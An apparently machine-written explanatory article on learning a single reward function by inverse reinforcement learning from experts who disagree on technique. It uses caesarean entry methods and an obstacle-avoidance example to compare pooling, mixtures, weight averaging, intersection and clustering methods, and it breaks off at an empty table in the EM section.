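# Learning one reward from experts who disagree on technique

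## What it means to learn a reward from several experts

Machines can learn a task from experts. Engineers record experts at work, or collect their judgements of other people's work, and a program uses those records to infer a reward function, which is a rule that gives a number to each action in each situation. The machine then acts to maximise these numbers over time. Researchers have mostly built such programs around one expert. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) finds that the classical imitation methods, and many recent ones, assume a single, near-optimal demonstrator. This assumption fits surgeons and drivers poorly, because good practitioners do the same job in different ways.

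In a caesarean section, one obstetrician may cut through the layers of the abdominal wall with a blade or scissors (sharp entry), while another makes a small cut and parts the tissue with her fingers (blunt entry). Obstetricians accept both methods. *Caesarean section surgical techniques* (2016), the long-term report of the randomised CORONIS trial, followed 13,153 women in seven countries for an average of 3.8 years and found no evidence favouring either method. Technique varies in other operations too. In *Global Technical Variations in Roux-en-Y Gastric Bypass*, Hany, Zidan and colleagues (2026) found wide differences among 245 surgeons in 47 countries. If a surgical robot learns from recordings of both obstetricians, how much should its reward function penalise cutting, and how much should it penalise stretching?

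### Rewards, policies and features

The usual mathematical description breaks a task into steps. Each step has a state $s$, which is the current situation (where the blade is, how far the incision has opened), and an action $a$. A policy $\pi$ assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each possible action. A demonstration is a recorded sequence of states and actions from a person doing the task, who is called the demonstrator.

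A machine could copy an expert's actions without learning a reward. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the weakness of this with a robot that has to drive across a city quickly. If the robot has only copied an expert's right turn at one junction, it has no basis for choosing a turn at a junction the expert never visited, but if it has learned that the expert favours fast roads with few stop signs, it can plan a new route. Inferring a reward from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) because ordinary reinforcement learning runs the other way, from a given reward to behaviour.

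Someone still has to decide what the reward may depend on. These measured properties are the features, $\phi$, and the simplest reward is a weighted sum of them:

$$r(s,a) = w\cdot\phi(s,a) = w_1\phi_1(s,a) + \dots + w_k\phi_k(s,a)$$

Each weight $w_i$ sets how much feature $i$ counts, and whether it counts for or against. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) list features for motorway driving, including following distance, speed, distance from the kerb and a slight preference for the middle lane. They wrote that both of them could drive but neither was confident of being able to write down the weights, which is the reason for inferring them.

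A policy's feature expectations are the totals of each feature that it runs up on average:

$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\phi(s_t,a_t)\;\middle|\;\pi\right]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over many runs, $t$ counts the steps, and $\gamma$, a discount factor between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. The long-run value of a policy is then $w\cdot\mu(\pi)$. Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore have the same value under every linear reward, even if their behavior looks different.

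In an invented example, each abdominal entry is scored on cutting and stretching. A sharp entry totals 4 for cutting and 1 for stretching, while a blunt entry totals 1 and 4. The first surgeon's weights are −0.5 for cutting and −1 for stretching, so she scores a sharp entry at −3 and a blunt one at −4.5. Her colleague's weights are reversed, and so are the scores, which means each surgeon uses the technique that scores higher under her own weights.

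### From behaviour back to a reward

To run the inference, a program needs some assumption about how behaviour depends on reward. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, supplied what became a standard one:

$$P(\tau\mid w) = \frac{1}{Z(w)}\exp\big(w\cdot f(\tau)\big),\qquad Z(w)=\sum_{\tau'}\exp\big(w\cdot f(\tau')\big)$$

The symbol $\tau$ stands for one complete way of doing the task from start to finish, and $f(\tau)$ for its feature totals, so $w\cdot f(\tau)$ is its total reward. $Z(w)$ adds up the same exponential over every possible way $\tau'$ of doing the task, which makes the probabilities sum to one. Ways with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra point of reward multiplies the odds by about 2.7. In the invented example, if the only choices are the two entries, the gap of 1.5 points means that each surgeon uses her favourite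 about 4.5 times as often as the other. (This version of the formula holds where an action fully determines what happens next. Where chance intervenes, Ziebart and colleagues multiply in the probabilities of the chance events, as an approximation.)

Many probability distributions reproduce the demonstrators' average features. The exponential one is used because it has the greatest entropy, or randomness, and so adds no preference beyond what those averages require. Fitting it is simple in principle. The program searches for the weights that make the recorded demonstrations most probable. As *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) explains, it adjusts the weights in the direction given by the demonstrated feature totals minus the totals that the current weights predict. It stops when the two totals match.

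Agreement does not mean that the program has found the demonstrator's true reward. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives three reasons. A constant reward makes every behaviour optimal, including the observed one. Rescaling a reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged. And one behaviour can be the best available under two quite different rewards. (Under the maximum-entropy formula rescaling does matter, since larger weights predict more consistent choices. There the size of the weights absorbs how reliably the demonstrator does what she prefers.)

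Abbeel and Ng showed that this ambiguity is tolerable for plain imitation. If the weights have length at most 1, and the learner's feature expectations lie within a distance $\epsilon$ of the expert's, then the two policies differ in value by at most $\epsilon$, whatever the true weights are. The learner therefore performs about as well as the expert, even if nobody knows what the expert valued. But two experts with different techniques usually have different feature expectations, and the guarantee provides no basis for choosing which to match.

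For other purposes the true reward does matter. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish imitating a person from learning what that person wants, where a wrong reward defeats the purpose. Finding out whether two surgeons differ in their aims or only in their habits requires learning what they want. Skalse and Abate add that any assumption about how wants relate to behaviour will be partly false for human beings, and they cite experiments in which a false assumption led to large errors in the inferred reward.

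Differences between demonstrators can reduce ambiguity about the reward. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves, for a class of problems with quadratic rewards, that observing two agents with the same reward but different discount rates or different dynamics can, under certain conditions, determine that reward up to an additive constant. The proof assumes that the agents share a reward, which is uncertain for two surgeons who disagree about technique.

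### Four reasons why demonstrations differ

Two recordings of the same operation can differ because of technique, skill, circumstances or noise. Technique is a way of doing the task that a competent practitioner chooses and can defend. Skill is how well she carries it out, and it affects patients. *Supporting laparoscopic general surgery training with digital technology* reviews research in which at least ten peers rated a video from each of twenty American weight-loss surgeons. Surgeons with higher scores had lower rates of complications and death, after adjustment for risk.

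Circumstances include the patient, the road and the equipment. A surgeon who normally parts tissue with her fingers may cut because she finds scarring from an earlier operation, and a program with no feature for scar tissue will attribute the cut to a change in her preferences. Noise is whatever is left over, such as slips, tremor and faulty sensors. There can be a lot of it. Ziebart and colleagues discarded roughly 30% of the trips in their taxi GPS data because they were too short, too circular or too noisy.

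Watching the same surgeon repeatedly helps separate noise from circumstance, because variation across similar patients is mostly noise, while variation that follows the patient's condition is circumstance. Telling technique from skill is harder and requires data on outcomes, preferably from an experiment. In CORONIS, a computer allocated the techniques at random, and the investigators admitted only women for whom there was no clear reason to use a particular one, so differences between patients were unlikely to be mistaken for differences between techniques. In ordinary recordings, techniques are not assigned at random, and a surgeon known for blunt entry may also get the difficult cases.

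The model can also confuse the sources. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) describes a common baseline in which all demonstrators share one reward, and demonstrator $k$ picks action $a$ in state $s$ with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta_k Q_k(s,a))$. Here $Q_k$ is the long-run value of the action, and $\beta_k$ measures how closely the demonstrator follows the reward. When $\beta_k$ is near zero she acts at random, and when it is high she nearly always takes the best action. The engineer fixes $\beta_k$ beforehand from a declared level of performance, so the model represents skill and noise but not technique. If a surgeon uses a minority technique and the engineer rates her as competent, her recordings pull the shared reward towards her habits. If the engineer gives her a lower rating for departing from the majority, the model treats her technique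 as error.

### A test for legitimate disagreement

Legitimate disagreement is a difference between competent experts that does not come from error, carelessness or lack of skill. As a working test, a disagreement is legitimate if both experts are competent, each can give reasons for her way of doing the task, and neither way is known to produce better outcomes overall.

Sharp and blunt entry meet the conditions, but they meet the third only on the evidence so far. In CORONIS, the risk of a later abdominal hernia after blunt entry was 0.66 times the risk after sharp entry, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.39 to 1.11. The data therefore fit anything from a 61% lower risk to an 11% higher one, and the investigators said the trial was too small to detect modest differences in rare but serious events. A larger trial could show that one side of what is now a legitimate disagreement is mistaken.

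The word "overall" causes more trouble, because whether outcomes favour one technique depends on how much weight each outcome gets. CORONIS also compared two materials for stitching the uterus, chromic catgut and a synthetic called polyglactin-910, and again found no evidence of a difference in the main outcomes. But polyglactin costs at least twice as much, and the investigators recommended catgut in appropriate settings. A hospital that counts money will conclude that the surgeons who prefer polyglactin are now wrong. A surgeon who counts only harm to the patient can reply that the trial's estimate for uterine rupture in a later pregnancy was about three times higher with catgut, though the interval (0.32 to 29.29) is too wide to rule out much. The learner is supposed to infer these weights, but people have to settle at least some of them before they can apply the test.

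### Averaging, grouping, or modelling each expert

Once a disagreement passes the test, an engineer has three main options. The first, pooling, fits one reward or policy to all the data as if one person had produced it. Ziebart and colleagues fitted a single "collective" set of weights over 22 road features to over 100,000 miles of driving by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. On trips held back for testing, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the real one on average, compared with 72.4% for a model based on expected travel time. But an average over drivers can hide a driver whom the shared weights fit badly.

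Pooling the two obstetricians' recordings loses more information. If half the recordings show each kind of entry, and those are the only two options, the maximum-entropy fit requires only that cutting and stretching have the same weight. Weights of −1 and −1 fit, but so do 0 and 0, or 5 and 5, which would reward the robot for damaging tissue. Comparing the recordings with clumsier entries that neither surgeon makes would push the weights below zero, but the weights still wouldn't show that one surgeon minds cutting more and the other minds stretching more. Weights of −1 and −1 also give a half-and-half entry, with totals of 2.5 for cutting and 2.5 for stretching, the same score as the two real techniques, although nobody has demonstrated it.

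Clustering sorts the demonstrations into groups and learns a separate reward for each, such as one for blunt entries and one for sharp entries. Conditioning learns a single model that takes the demonstrator's identity or style as an input. That model can learn what the experts have in common from all the demonstrations, but somebody must then choose whose style the machine uses on a given patient.

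### Demonstrations, ratings and comparisons

How much of the experts' disagreement appears in the data depends on what the engineers collect. A demonstration records what an expert did in the circumstances she faced, but not what she thought of the alternatives. She may consider her colleague's technique equally good.

Ratings score finished work, and they can cover work that the rater would never do herself. But raters use scales differently, and may mark down an unfamiliar technique as poor skill. *Surgeon Skill and Perioperative Outcomes in Robot-Assisted Partial Nephrectomy*, on an operation that removes part of a kidney, acknowledges that its scoring system did not account for certain technical variations, the patient's other illnesses or the complexity of the procedure. The reviewers also did not see details of the patient or the tumour. Such scores can combine three of the four sources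 of difference in one number.

In a pairwise comparison, an expert chooses the better of two pieces of work. This avoids the problem of harsh and lenient scales, but a single answer doesn't record how strong the preference is. The usual model makes the probability that someone picks $A$ over $B$ equal to $\exp(r(A))/[\exp(r(A))+\exp(r(B))]$, which is the maximum-entropy formula with only two options. Engineers often fit it with a reward model, a network trained on people's ratings or comparisons to score outputs. If half the experts always choose blunt entry and half always choose sharp, the pooled answers split evenly and the two techniques get equal rewards, just as they would from a panel with no preference. Distinguishing the two panels requires a record of who gave each answer.

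### What each kind of evidence can settle

Proofs establish what follows from stated assumptions in every case that meets them. Whether real surgeons or drivers meet them is a separate matter.

In simulations, researchers can check the learned reward because they wrote the true one. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, recommend measuring how much value the learned policy loses relative to the expert's policy under the true reward, which nobody knows for a real surgeon. But simulations are less realistic. Programs often stand in for the experts, and Skalse and Abate point to observable differences between human data and data generated from the standard assumptions. Robot trials involve human demonstrators and real contact forces, though a laboratory task with a few volunteers is still very different from surgery.

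Recordings of experts show how much their practice varies, but not why. Surveys can collect experts' reasons, though what people report may differ from what they do. Many professionals can rate the same language-model answer, which holds the circumstances fixed, so the remaining differences come from the judges. However, agreement about written answers may not carry over to physical techniques such as those used in driving or surgery.

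The record of deployed systems is the only direct evidence of harm in ordinary use and of who was held responsible for it. It is also the hardest evidence to interpret, because an accident has many possible causes, and outsiders cannot trace it to how the company combined its experts' input unless the company discloses its method.

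## What can be proved about averaging experts

An engineer who pools several experts has to decide what to average. She can average their actions at each moment. She can average whole behaviours by having the machine pick one expert at random and follow that expert for the entire task, which is called the uniform mixture. Or she can average the weights in the experts' reward functions and have the machine plan with the averaged reward. These methods produce very different behaviour from the same recordings, and a theorem that supports one may not apply to another.

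### One obstacle, two ways round it

Suppose an obstacle stands in the middle of a road, and let $y$ be a car's sideways position when it reaches the obstacle. For simplicity, assume the car can take only three paths: left ($y=-1$), right ($y=+1$), or straight ahead ($y=0$), which ends in a collision. Half the experts always pass on the left, and the other half always pass on the right.

The mean of their actions is $y=0$, so a car that averages actions hits the obstacle. Real programs do this, and *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) describes the same failure for a racing driver who sometimes steers left and sometimes right. Behaviour cloning, the usual way to copy actions, adjusts a policy to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. If the policy can only produce a bell curve of fixed width, the best fit has the centre $m$ that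 minimises the average squared error. Here that error is $1+m^2$, so the best centre is 0.

The uniform mixture chooses an expert at random and follows that expert for the whole run, so it goes left half the time, right half the time, and never collides. If clearing the obstacle takes two steering movements in the same direction, a car that chooses again before each movement will steer once each way in half its runs and finish back in the middle.

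Averaging weights requires a reward function, here $w\cdot y$, with $w=-5$ for an expert who favours the left and $w=+5$ for one who favours the right. Under the maximum-entropy formula, each expert takes her own side about 99.3% of the time. The average of the two weights is 0, which gives all three paths the same reward, so the car chooses each equally often and collides in a third of its runs.

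A pooled maximum-entropy fit instead matches the recorded average of $y$, which is 0, so it also gives $w=0$ and takes each path a third of the time. The two methods agree here only because the experts are evenly split. If 70% of the experts passed on the left, averaging the weights would give $w=-2$ and a collision rate of 12%, while the pooled fit would give $w\approx-0.64$ and a collision rate of 29%.

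| Method (experts split evenly) | Left | Middle (collision) | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean action | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Uniform mixture | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Mean of the experts' weights | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Pooled maximum-entropy fit, feature $y$ | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Pooled fit, features $y$ and $y^2$, with 2% of demonstrations through the middle | 49% | 2% | 49% |

The last row shows a repair. The feature $y^2$ equals 1 on either side and 0 in the middle, so a positive weight on it rewards the car for avoiding the obstacle. If 2% of the demonstrations go through the middle, the fit has to satisfy

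$$\frac{1}{1+2e^{w}}=0.02,$$

which gives $w=\ln 24.5\approx 3.2$. If no demonstration goes through the middle, no finite weight is large enough, and the fit pushes $w$ upwards for ever unless the engineer penalises large weights. (A car that samples from the fitted probabilities still collides 2% of the time. A car that always takes the path with the highest reward never does, though it needs some way to break the tie between left and right.)

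So pooling a reward can work here, but only if somebody thought to include $y^2$. That is easy when there is a visible obstacle, but much harder when the bad compromise is an untried, half-and-half mix of two surgical techniques.

Ke and colleagues instead changed the measure of mismatch between learner and experts. Behaviour cloning minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is infinite if the learner never does something that the experts do, but has no explicit penalty for doing things they don't. A simple policy therefore spreads its probability over both sides and the gap between them. The reversed divergence heavily penalises actions the experts would hardly ever take, but has no explicit penalty for leaving out one side, so the learner settles on always going left or always going right. In their experiments, policies trained with the reversed divergence settled on one of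 the demonstrated behaviours, while policies trained with the usual measures interpolated between them.

Which side the policy settles on depends on how common each side is and on the policy's starting values. This hardly matters for a racing car, but for a surgical robot, an arbitrary starting value could determine whose technique every patient gets.

### The strongest case for pooling

The best theoretical support for pooling comes from Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*. They assume that there is one true weight vector $w^*$ and that expert $i$ has a noisy copy of it:

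$$w_i=w^*+\eta_i$$

The noise vectors $\eta_i$ are independent draws from the same distribution. Each expert acts optimally under her own slightly wrong weights, and the learner sees one recording from each. The learner aims to do well under $w^*$, which neither it nor any expert has.

Their argument has two stages, and the first compares the learner with the uniform mixture. A policy that matches the recordings' average features, as those from maximum-entropy IRL and Abbeel and Ng's method do, has nearly the mixture's value under $w^*$. The recordings are finite, however, so their average differs somewhat from the mixture's true feature expectations. To keep the gap in value below $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, it is enough to have

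$$n\;\ge\;\frac{72\,d\,\ln(2/\delta)}{\epsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

experts, where $d$ is the number of features and $\gamma$ the discount factor. Take $d=5$, $\delta=0.05$, $\epsilon=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$. The formula then asks for about 133,000 experts, with a recording of at least 40 steps from each. (Under the theorem's limits on the size of weights and features, total reward runs from about −22 to 22, so a gap of 1 is a little over 2% of the range.) With 25 experts and one recording each, the formula allows a gap of 73, which is larger than the whole range and therefore guarantees nothing.

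This sufficient condition comes from a general inequality about averages of bounded quantities, and far fewer experts may be enough. Noothigattu and colleagues ran simulations with only 50 recordings of 30 steps each. In one, a boat sailed around a grid whose squares had ten features, a case for which the formula would require about a million experts at $\epsilon=1$. The learner's reward was still so close to the mixture's that the two curves are almost indistinguishable on the graph.

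The first stage holds for any set of weights $w_1,\dots,w_n$, including those of two camps of experts with opposite techniques. But its guarantee covers only rewards that are linear in the chosen features, which can make it weak. In the obstacle example, if $y$ is the only feature, a car that always drives into the obstacle matches the uniform mixture perfectly, because both have an average $y$ of 0. Noothigattu and colleagues explicitly assume features rich enough to capture complex behaviour, and in practice most of the safety of the result depends on that assumption.

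The second stage asks whether the uniform mixture is any good, and here like-mindedness does matter. Let $\pi_i$ be expert $i$'s policy and $\pi^*$ the best policy under $w^*$. By her own weights expert $i$ does at least as well with $\pi_i$ as with $\pi^*$. Anything she loses under the true weights must therefore come from her noise:

$$\text{loss}_i\;\le\;\eta_i\cdot\big(\mu(\pi_i)-\mu(\pi^*)\big)$$

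Each entry in the bracket is at most $2/(1-\gamma)$ in size. If the noise on each weight is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected loss is at most $2d\sigma/(1-\gamma)$. Noothigattu and colleagues write this as $O(d\sigma)$, since the bound is proportional to the number of features $d$ and to the noise $\sigma$. With five features and $\gamma=0.9$, a $\sigma$ of 0.01 limits the expected loss to 1, and a $\sigma$ of 0.1 limits it only to 10.

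Recruiting more experts does not shrink this loss, because the mixture still includes people with mistaken weights. A better proof cannot remove the dependence on $d$ either, because Noothigattu and colleagues construct a task in which one action is worth $d\sigma/2$ and many others are worth nothing. Small errors on about half the features can add up to favour a worthless action, and a constant fraction of the experts choose one.

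In the sailing simulation, the mixture's reward fell from 14.27 at $\sigma=0.5$ to 9.84 at $\sigma=1$. In a second task, crossing a room to fetch milk while soothing crying babies and avoiding quiet ones, it fell from 3.93 to 0.39. The true weights in both tasks were at most 1 in size, so at $\sigma=1$ the noise was as large as the weights themselves.

### Why more data may not reveal the best policy

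Matching averages leaves a loss that never goes away, but Noothigattu and colleagues proved that no method does better in the worst case. They wrote that this surprised them and that they had spent significant effort trying to prove the opposite.

The proof uses a task with a single situation and three actions. Action $a$ scores 0.5 on each of two features. Action $b$ scores 1 on the first feature and $-q$ on the second, where $q$ is a positive number. Action $c$ scores $-q$ on the first and 1 on the second. The true weights are equal, $(v,v)$, so $a$ is worth $v$, while $b$ and $c$ are each worth $v(1-q)$. Action $a$ is therefore best.

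An expert whose noise raises her first weight well above her second will still choose $b$, and one with the opposite noise will choose $c$. When $q$ is tiny, almost any imbalance between the weights makes $b$ or $c$ look better than $a$, so hardly any experts choose $a$. As $q$ grows, more experts choose $a$, and at some value of $q$ exactly a third of the experts choose each action.

Adding four more features that repeat the pattern with the roles of the actions rotated gives three candidate truths. Action $a$ is best under one, $b$ under another, and $c$ under the third, but all three produce the same data, with a third of the experts choosing each action. Given these data, any algorithm must assign at least one action a probability of one third or less. If that action is the best one, the algorithm does no better than the uniform mixture. Even infinitely many experts would not help, because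 a third of them would still choose each action.

The result concerns a task built to be difficult. For tasks with one situation, Gaussian noise, and enough features relative to the number of actions, Noothigattu and colleagues also give an algorithm that can beat the mixture whenever the data do determine the best action. They tested it on 500 simulated experts, with 1,000 repetitions at each setting. When $q$ was small, the most popular action was almost always wrong. Except at extremely small $q$, the algorithm found the best action essentially every time, even where very few experts had chosen it.

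### When the experts are not like-minded

An algorithm that recommends what almost no expert does is impressive if the experts differ only by random error. But if they belong to two schools, each with good reasons for its technique, the algorithm may be recommending a compromise that both schools would reject.

Noothigattu and colleagues defend their assumption with an analogy from the philosopher John Rawls. People share moral rules as speakers share a grammar, but lapses of memory and attention mean their behaviour only approximates those rules. On this account, any departure from the shared rules is a mistake, so the assumption excludes legitimate disagreement. They acknowledge part of this problem, warning that the pooled policy may not be coherent when rewards diverge widely.

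The theorem has no term for what an individual expert loses when a learner mixes techniques. In the earlier example, each obstetrician scores her own technique at −3 and a random mixture of the two at −3.75, so the mixture leaves her 0.75 worse off. The average of their weights gives sharp, blunt and half-and-half entries the same score, so by that standard a pooled learner loses nothing whichever it uses.

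To check the assumption from recordings, an engineer needs to find out whether the experts' weights gather around one centre or several, which means watching each expert in varied situations. Distinct groups of behaviour are not enough to refute the assumption, because the three-action example produces three groups from a single cloud of weights. The problem is harder if the recordings don't show which expert made them. *TRAIL-IRL* (2026) gives a theorem for unlabelled recordings from experts who differ both in their rewards and in how consistently they follow them. The model is identifiable if any two versions of it, other than relabellings of the groups, assign different probabilities to some recording. That recording may have to be long, and there may be no single length that works for every pair. Methods that sort the recordings into groups rely on some condition of this kind.

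A compromise can still be right when the experts fall into two schools. In the three-action example with $q=0.1$, if one camp cares only about the first feature and the other only about the second, each scores its favourite at 1 and the other camp's favourite at −0.1. A coin flip between the two favourites is therefore worth 0.45 to each camp. Averaging the weights selects action $a$, which is worth 0.5 to each, so both camps prefer it to the coin flip. In the obstacle example, the middle course was the worst outcome for everybody. Averaged weights can reflect this difference between the tasks only through the features.

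This is an instance of a general argument for adding rewards together. As *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) explains, Harsanyi's aggregation theorem suggests that if people's utilities are correct, maximising a fixed weighted sum of them leads to outcomes where nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off.

Correct utilities are hard to infer from behaviour because behaviour does not reveal the scale of a reward. Yet *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) points out that doubling one person's rewards can change the best policy for the group. In the example above, doubling the first camp's weights makes the sum favour $b$, that camp's choice. Maximum-entropy weights are larger for more consistent experts, so averaging the weights gives those experts more influence, which the engineer may or may not want.

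Alamdari and colleagues borrow from voting theory instead. They treat every policy as a candidate and measure how highly an expert ranks it by the fraction of all policies she considers worse. This fraction does not depend on the scale of her reward. Adding up the experts' fractions for each policy gives a version of the Borda count, a voting rule that awards points by rank. A related rule lets a group of 40% of the experts veto up to about 40% of the policies, which gives a minority school some protection against a blend it finds unacceptable. Alamdari and colleagues compare earlier work on like-minded teachers to elections in which votes are noisy estimates of a true ranking, and their own work to elections in which voters want different things.

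### Experts who share a reward but face different conditions

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* proved that known differences in the conditions two experts work under can help determine a reward they share. For example, one surgeon's instruments may be stiffer than the other's, or one driver's road may be icier.

A single expert always leaves a good deal open. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the standard result. Pick any number $\Phi(s)$ for each state, and add to the reward the quantity

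$$\Phi(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')],$$

where $s'$ is the next state. The additions offset one another along the way, the best behaviour stays the same, and no quantity of recordings can show whether they were there. A reward recovered from one expert therefore has as many loose numbers in it as there are states.

A second expert who faces different dynamics removes most of this freedom, because an addition that is invisible in her conditions is usually visible in the other expert's. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into an exact test. Let $T^i_a$ be the table of probabilities with which action $a$ takes expert $i$ from each state to each other state, $\gamma_i$ her discount factor, $m$ the number of actions, $|S|$ the number of states and $I$ the identity matrix. Two experts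 with the same reward determine it, up to an added constant, if and only if

$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_m} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_m}\end{pmatrix}=2|S|-1.$$

The rank is the number of independent equations in the data. There are $2|S|$ unknowns, one long-run value per state for each expert. The one equation that is always missing is the one that would determine the constant.

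In 100 randomly generated tasks with 18 states, the rank was always 35, the value the test requires. Rolland and colleagues also recovered a reward on a grid of 100 squares from two experts who differed only in how often a random slip replaced their intended move (40% of the time for one, 20% for the other).

However, no number of experts can determine an unrestricted reward if some part of the state changes on its own, depending only on its previous value, as weather does for a driver. The engineer may not need to know the reward fully. On a grid with wind, experts from four different wind conditions provided enough information to plan correctly under a new one, although the reward remained uncertain. Restricting the reward to a few known features can also make it possible to determine the reward, as it did in a model of company investment with 400 states and three features.

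The shared reward is still an assumption, but it can be partly checked. Rolland and colleagues assume that each expert maximises reward plus a bonus for varied behaviour, so each reward has exactly one best policy. Under this assumption, two surgeons who behave differently in identical conditions must have different rewards. But real conditions are rarely identical, and a small unrecorded difference between patients would look the same as a difference between the surgeons' rewards.

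Another approach uses each expert to rule out possible rewards. In *Learning Safe Policies with Expert Guidance* (2018), experts work in separate environments with the same underlying reward weights. Each expert rules out the weights under which her own policy would be poor, and the learner keeps the weights that no expert rules out. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* extends the idea to imperfect demonstrators. The engineer specifies how far each demonstrator might fall short of optimal performance, and the method keeps only the rewards under which every demonstrator stays within their limit.

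The paper proves that pooling can do much worse than the intersection. For both its maximum-entropy baseline and a second baseline that uses rankings of the demonstrators, there are datasets on which the error never falls below a fixed amount, although the intersection gets arbitrarily close to the right set of rewards. The paper's simulation used a grid of 400 squares with 20 shortcuts, and 20 demonstrators who each knew one shortcut. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the pooled fit's error fell only from 0.564 to 0.550, while the intersection's error fell from 0.389 to 0.043. Pooling failed because nearly all the demonstrators did the wrong thing at any given shortcut.

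If we declare both groups of experts perfect in the obstacle example, the method keeps every reward that ranks left and right equally and the middle no higher. A constant reward also meets this condition, so the method needs a tie-break. It chooses the reward that best separates the demonstrators from a poor policy, such as acting at random. This reward is zero for the middle and split between the two sides. Nobody has to come up with $y^2$ beforehand, because each path has its own reward value.

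The intersection is less informative when the experts really want different things. It is never empty, because it always contains the constant reward, but each conflicting expert moves it towards rewards that score their techniques equally. Someone also has to set the declared limits, and setting one too tight can exclude the true reward.

### Looking for one acceptable answer

The learner may not need to reproduce the experts' disagreement. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) considers questions with many correct answers, where the learner needs to give only one. It assumes that the true standard of correctness belongs to a known list of candidate rewards, but it doesn't restrict how the demonstrators choose among correct answers, so half could always go left and half right. Experts who disagree on technique are then treated as sharing one reward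 that scores their techniques equally.

They proved that fitting the most probable policy can fail in this setting even when every demonstration is correct. Their example, adapted to the obstacle, has two candidate rewards, "either side is fine" and "anything is fine". Recordings of experts passing on the left and on the right fit both. At an obstacle not in the recordings, a fitted policy may follow the looser reward and drive straight into it.

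Their own method is a weighted vote among the candidate rewards. All candidates start with equal weight, and the learner answers each new question with the answer that has the most weight behind it. It then sees a demonstration and sets the weight of any candidate under which the demonstration would be wrong to zero. It doubles the weight of any surviving candidate under which its own answer would have been wrong, although it never finds out whether that answer was wrong.

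Adding "only left" and "only right" to the list makes four candidates. One demonstration of going left and one of going right eliminate these two. Left and right then have two votes each and the middle has one, so the car goes round. Joshi and colleagues prove that when the demonstrations are always correct, a learner with $N$ candidates makes at most $\log_2 N$ mistakes, however many answers are acceptable. With a million candidates, that is at most 19 mistakes.

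The proof treats a whole answer as a single action, which suits written responses better than an operation, where the patient's condition changes during the procedure. It also requires a list of candidate standards that includes the right one. If each surgeon thinks the other's technique is wrong, no candidate fits both surgeons' demonstrations, and the guarantee for always-correct demonstrations no longer applies. A more general version covers imperfect demonstrators, but it guarantees only that the learner will do nearly as well as they do.

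When demonstrators are imperfect, a learner that can offer two answers needs far fewer demonstrations than one that must give a single answer. *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (Chakraborty and Ma, 2026) illustrates this with a demonstrator who chooses between a good option and a bad one, and picks the good one slightly more than half the time. A learner that must choose one option has to work out which the demonstrator picks more often, and the number of demonstrations it needs grows like $1/\epsilon^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the tolerated shortfall. A learner that may return both options always includes the good one. In the general problem, the number of demonstrations needed by a learner that can offer two answers grows only like $1/\epsilon$. At $\epsilon=0.01$, that means roughly 100 demonstrations instead of 10,000, ignoring constants.

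The faster rate still holds when the learner must match the demonstrator under every reward on the list at once, which is the relevant case if experts hold different rewards. Chakraborty and Ma score the learner by the better of its answers, so the rate applies to a system that shows a surgeon two plans and lets her choose, but not to a driverless car that must commit to one side of an obstacle.

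## Simulated tests of methods that keep experts apart

In a simulation, the experimenter chooses each expert's true reward, so she can compare it with the reward a learner recovers from the recordings alone. One common measure is the expected value difference, the value the machine loses under the expert's true reward (0 is perfect). Another is the correlation between learned and true rewards over a set of recordings (1 is perfect).

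### Sorting recordings into groups

To learn a group's reward, a program needs to know which recordings belong to the group, but to sort the recordings it needs to know the rewards. Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, got round this with expectation-maximisation (EM), a general method that starts from a guess and alternates between two steps. The engineer picks the number of groups, and the program gives each group $j$ random reward weights $w_j$ and a share $\rho_j$ of the recordings. In the assignment step, it works out the probability that recording $\tau_i$ belongs to group $j$:

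$$z_{ij}=\frac{\rho_j\,P(\tau_i\mid w_j)}{\sum_l \rho_l\,P(\tau_i\mid w_l)}$$

Here $P(\tau_i\mid w_j)$ is the probability of the recorded actions if the expert had weights $w_j$. In the refitting step, the program sets each share $\rho_j$ to the average of $z_{ij}$ over all recordings. It then fits new weights to each group by ordinary IRL, counting recording $i$ in proportion to $z_{ij}$.

Suppose four obstetricians each perform five operations, and the program treats each surgeon's five operations as one recording. It starts with two groups of equal size. Under the guessed rewards, surgeons in group 1 choose sharp entry 60% of the time and those in group 2 choose it 40%. Surgeon B made four sharp entries and one blunt one. Her recording has probability $0.6^4\times0.4\approx0.0518$ in group 1 and $0.4^4\times0.6\approx0.0154$ in group 2, so she belongs to group 1 with probability $0.0518/(0.0518+0.0154)\approx0.77$.

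| Surgeon | Sharp entries | Blunt entries | Probability of group 1, first round | Probability of group 1, second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
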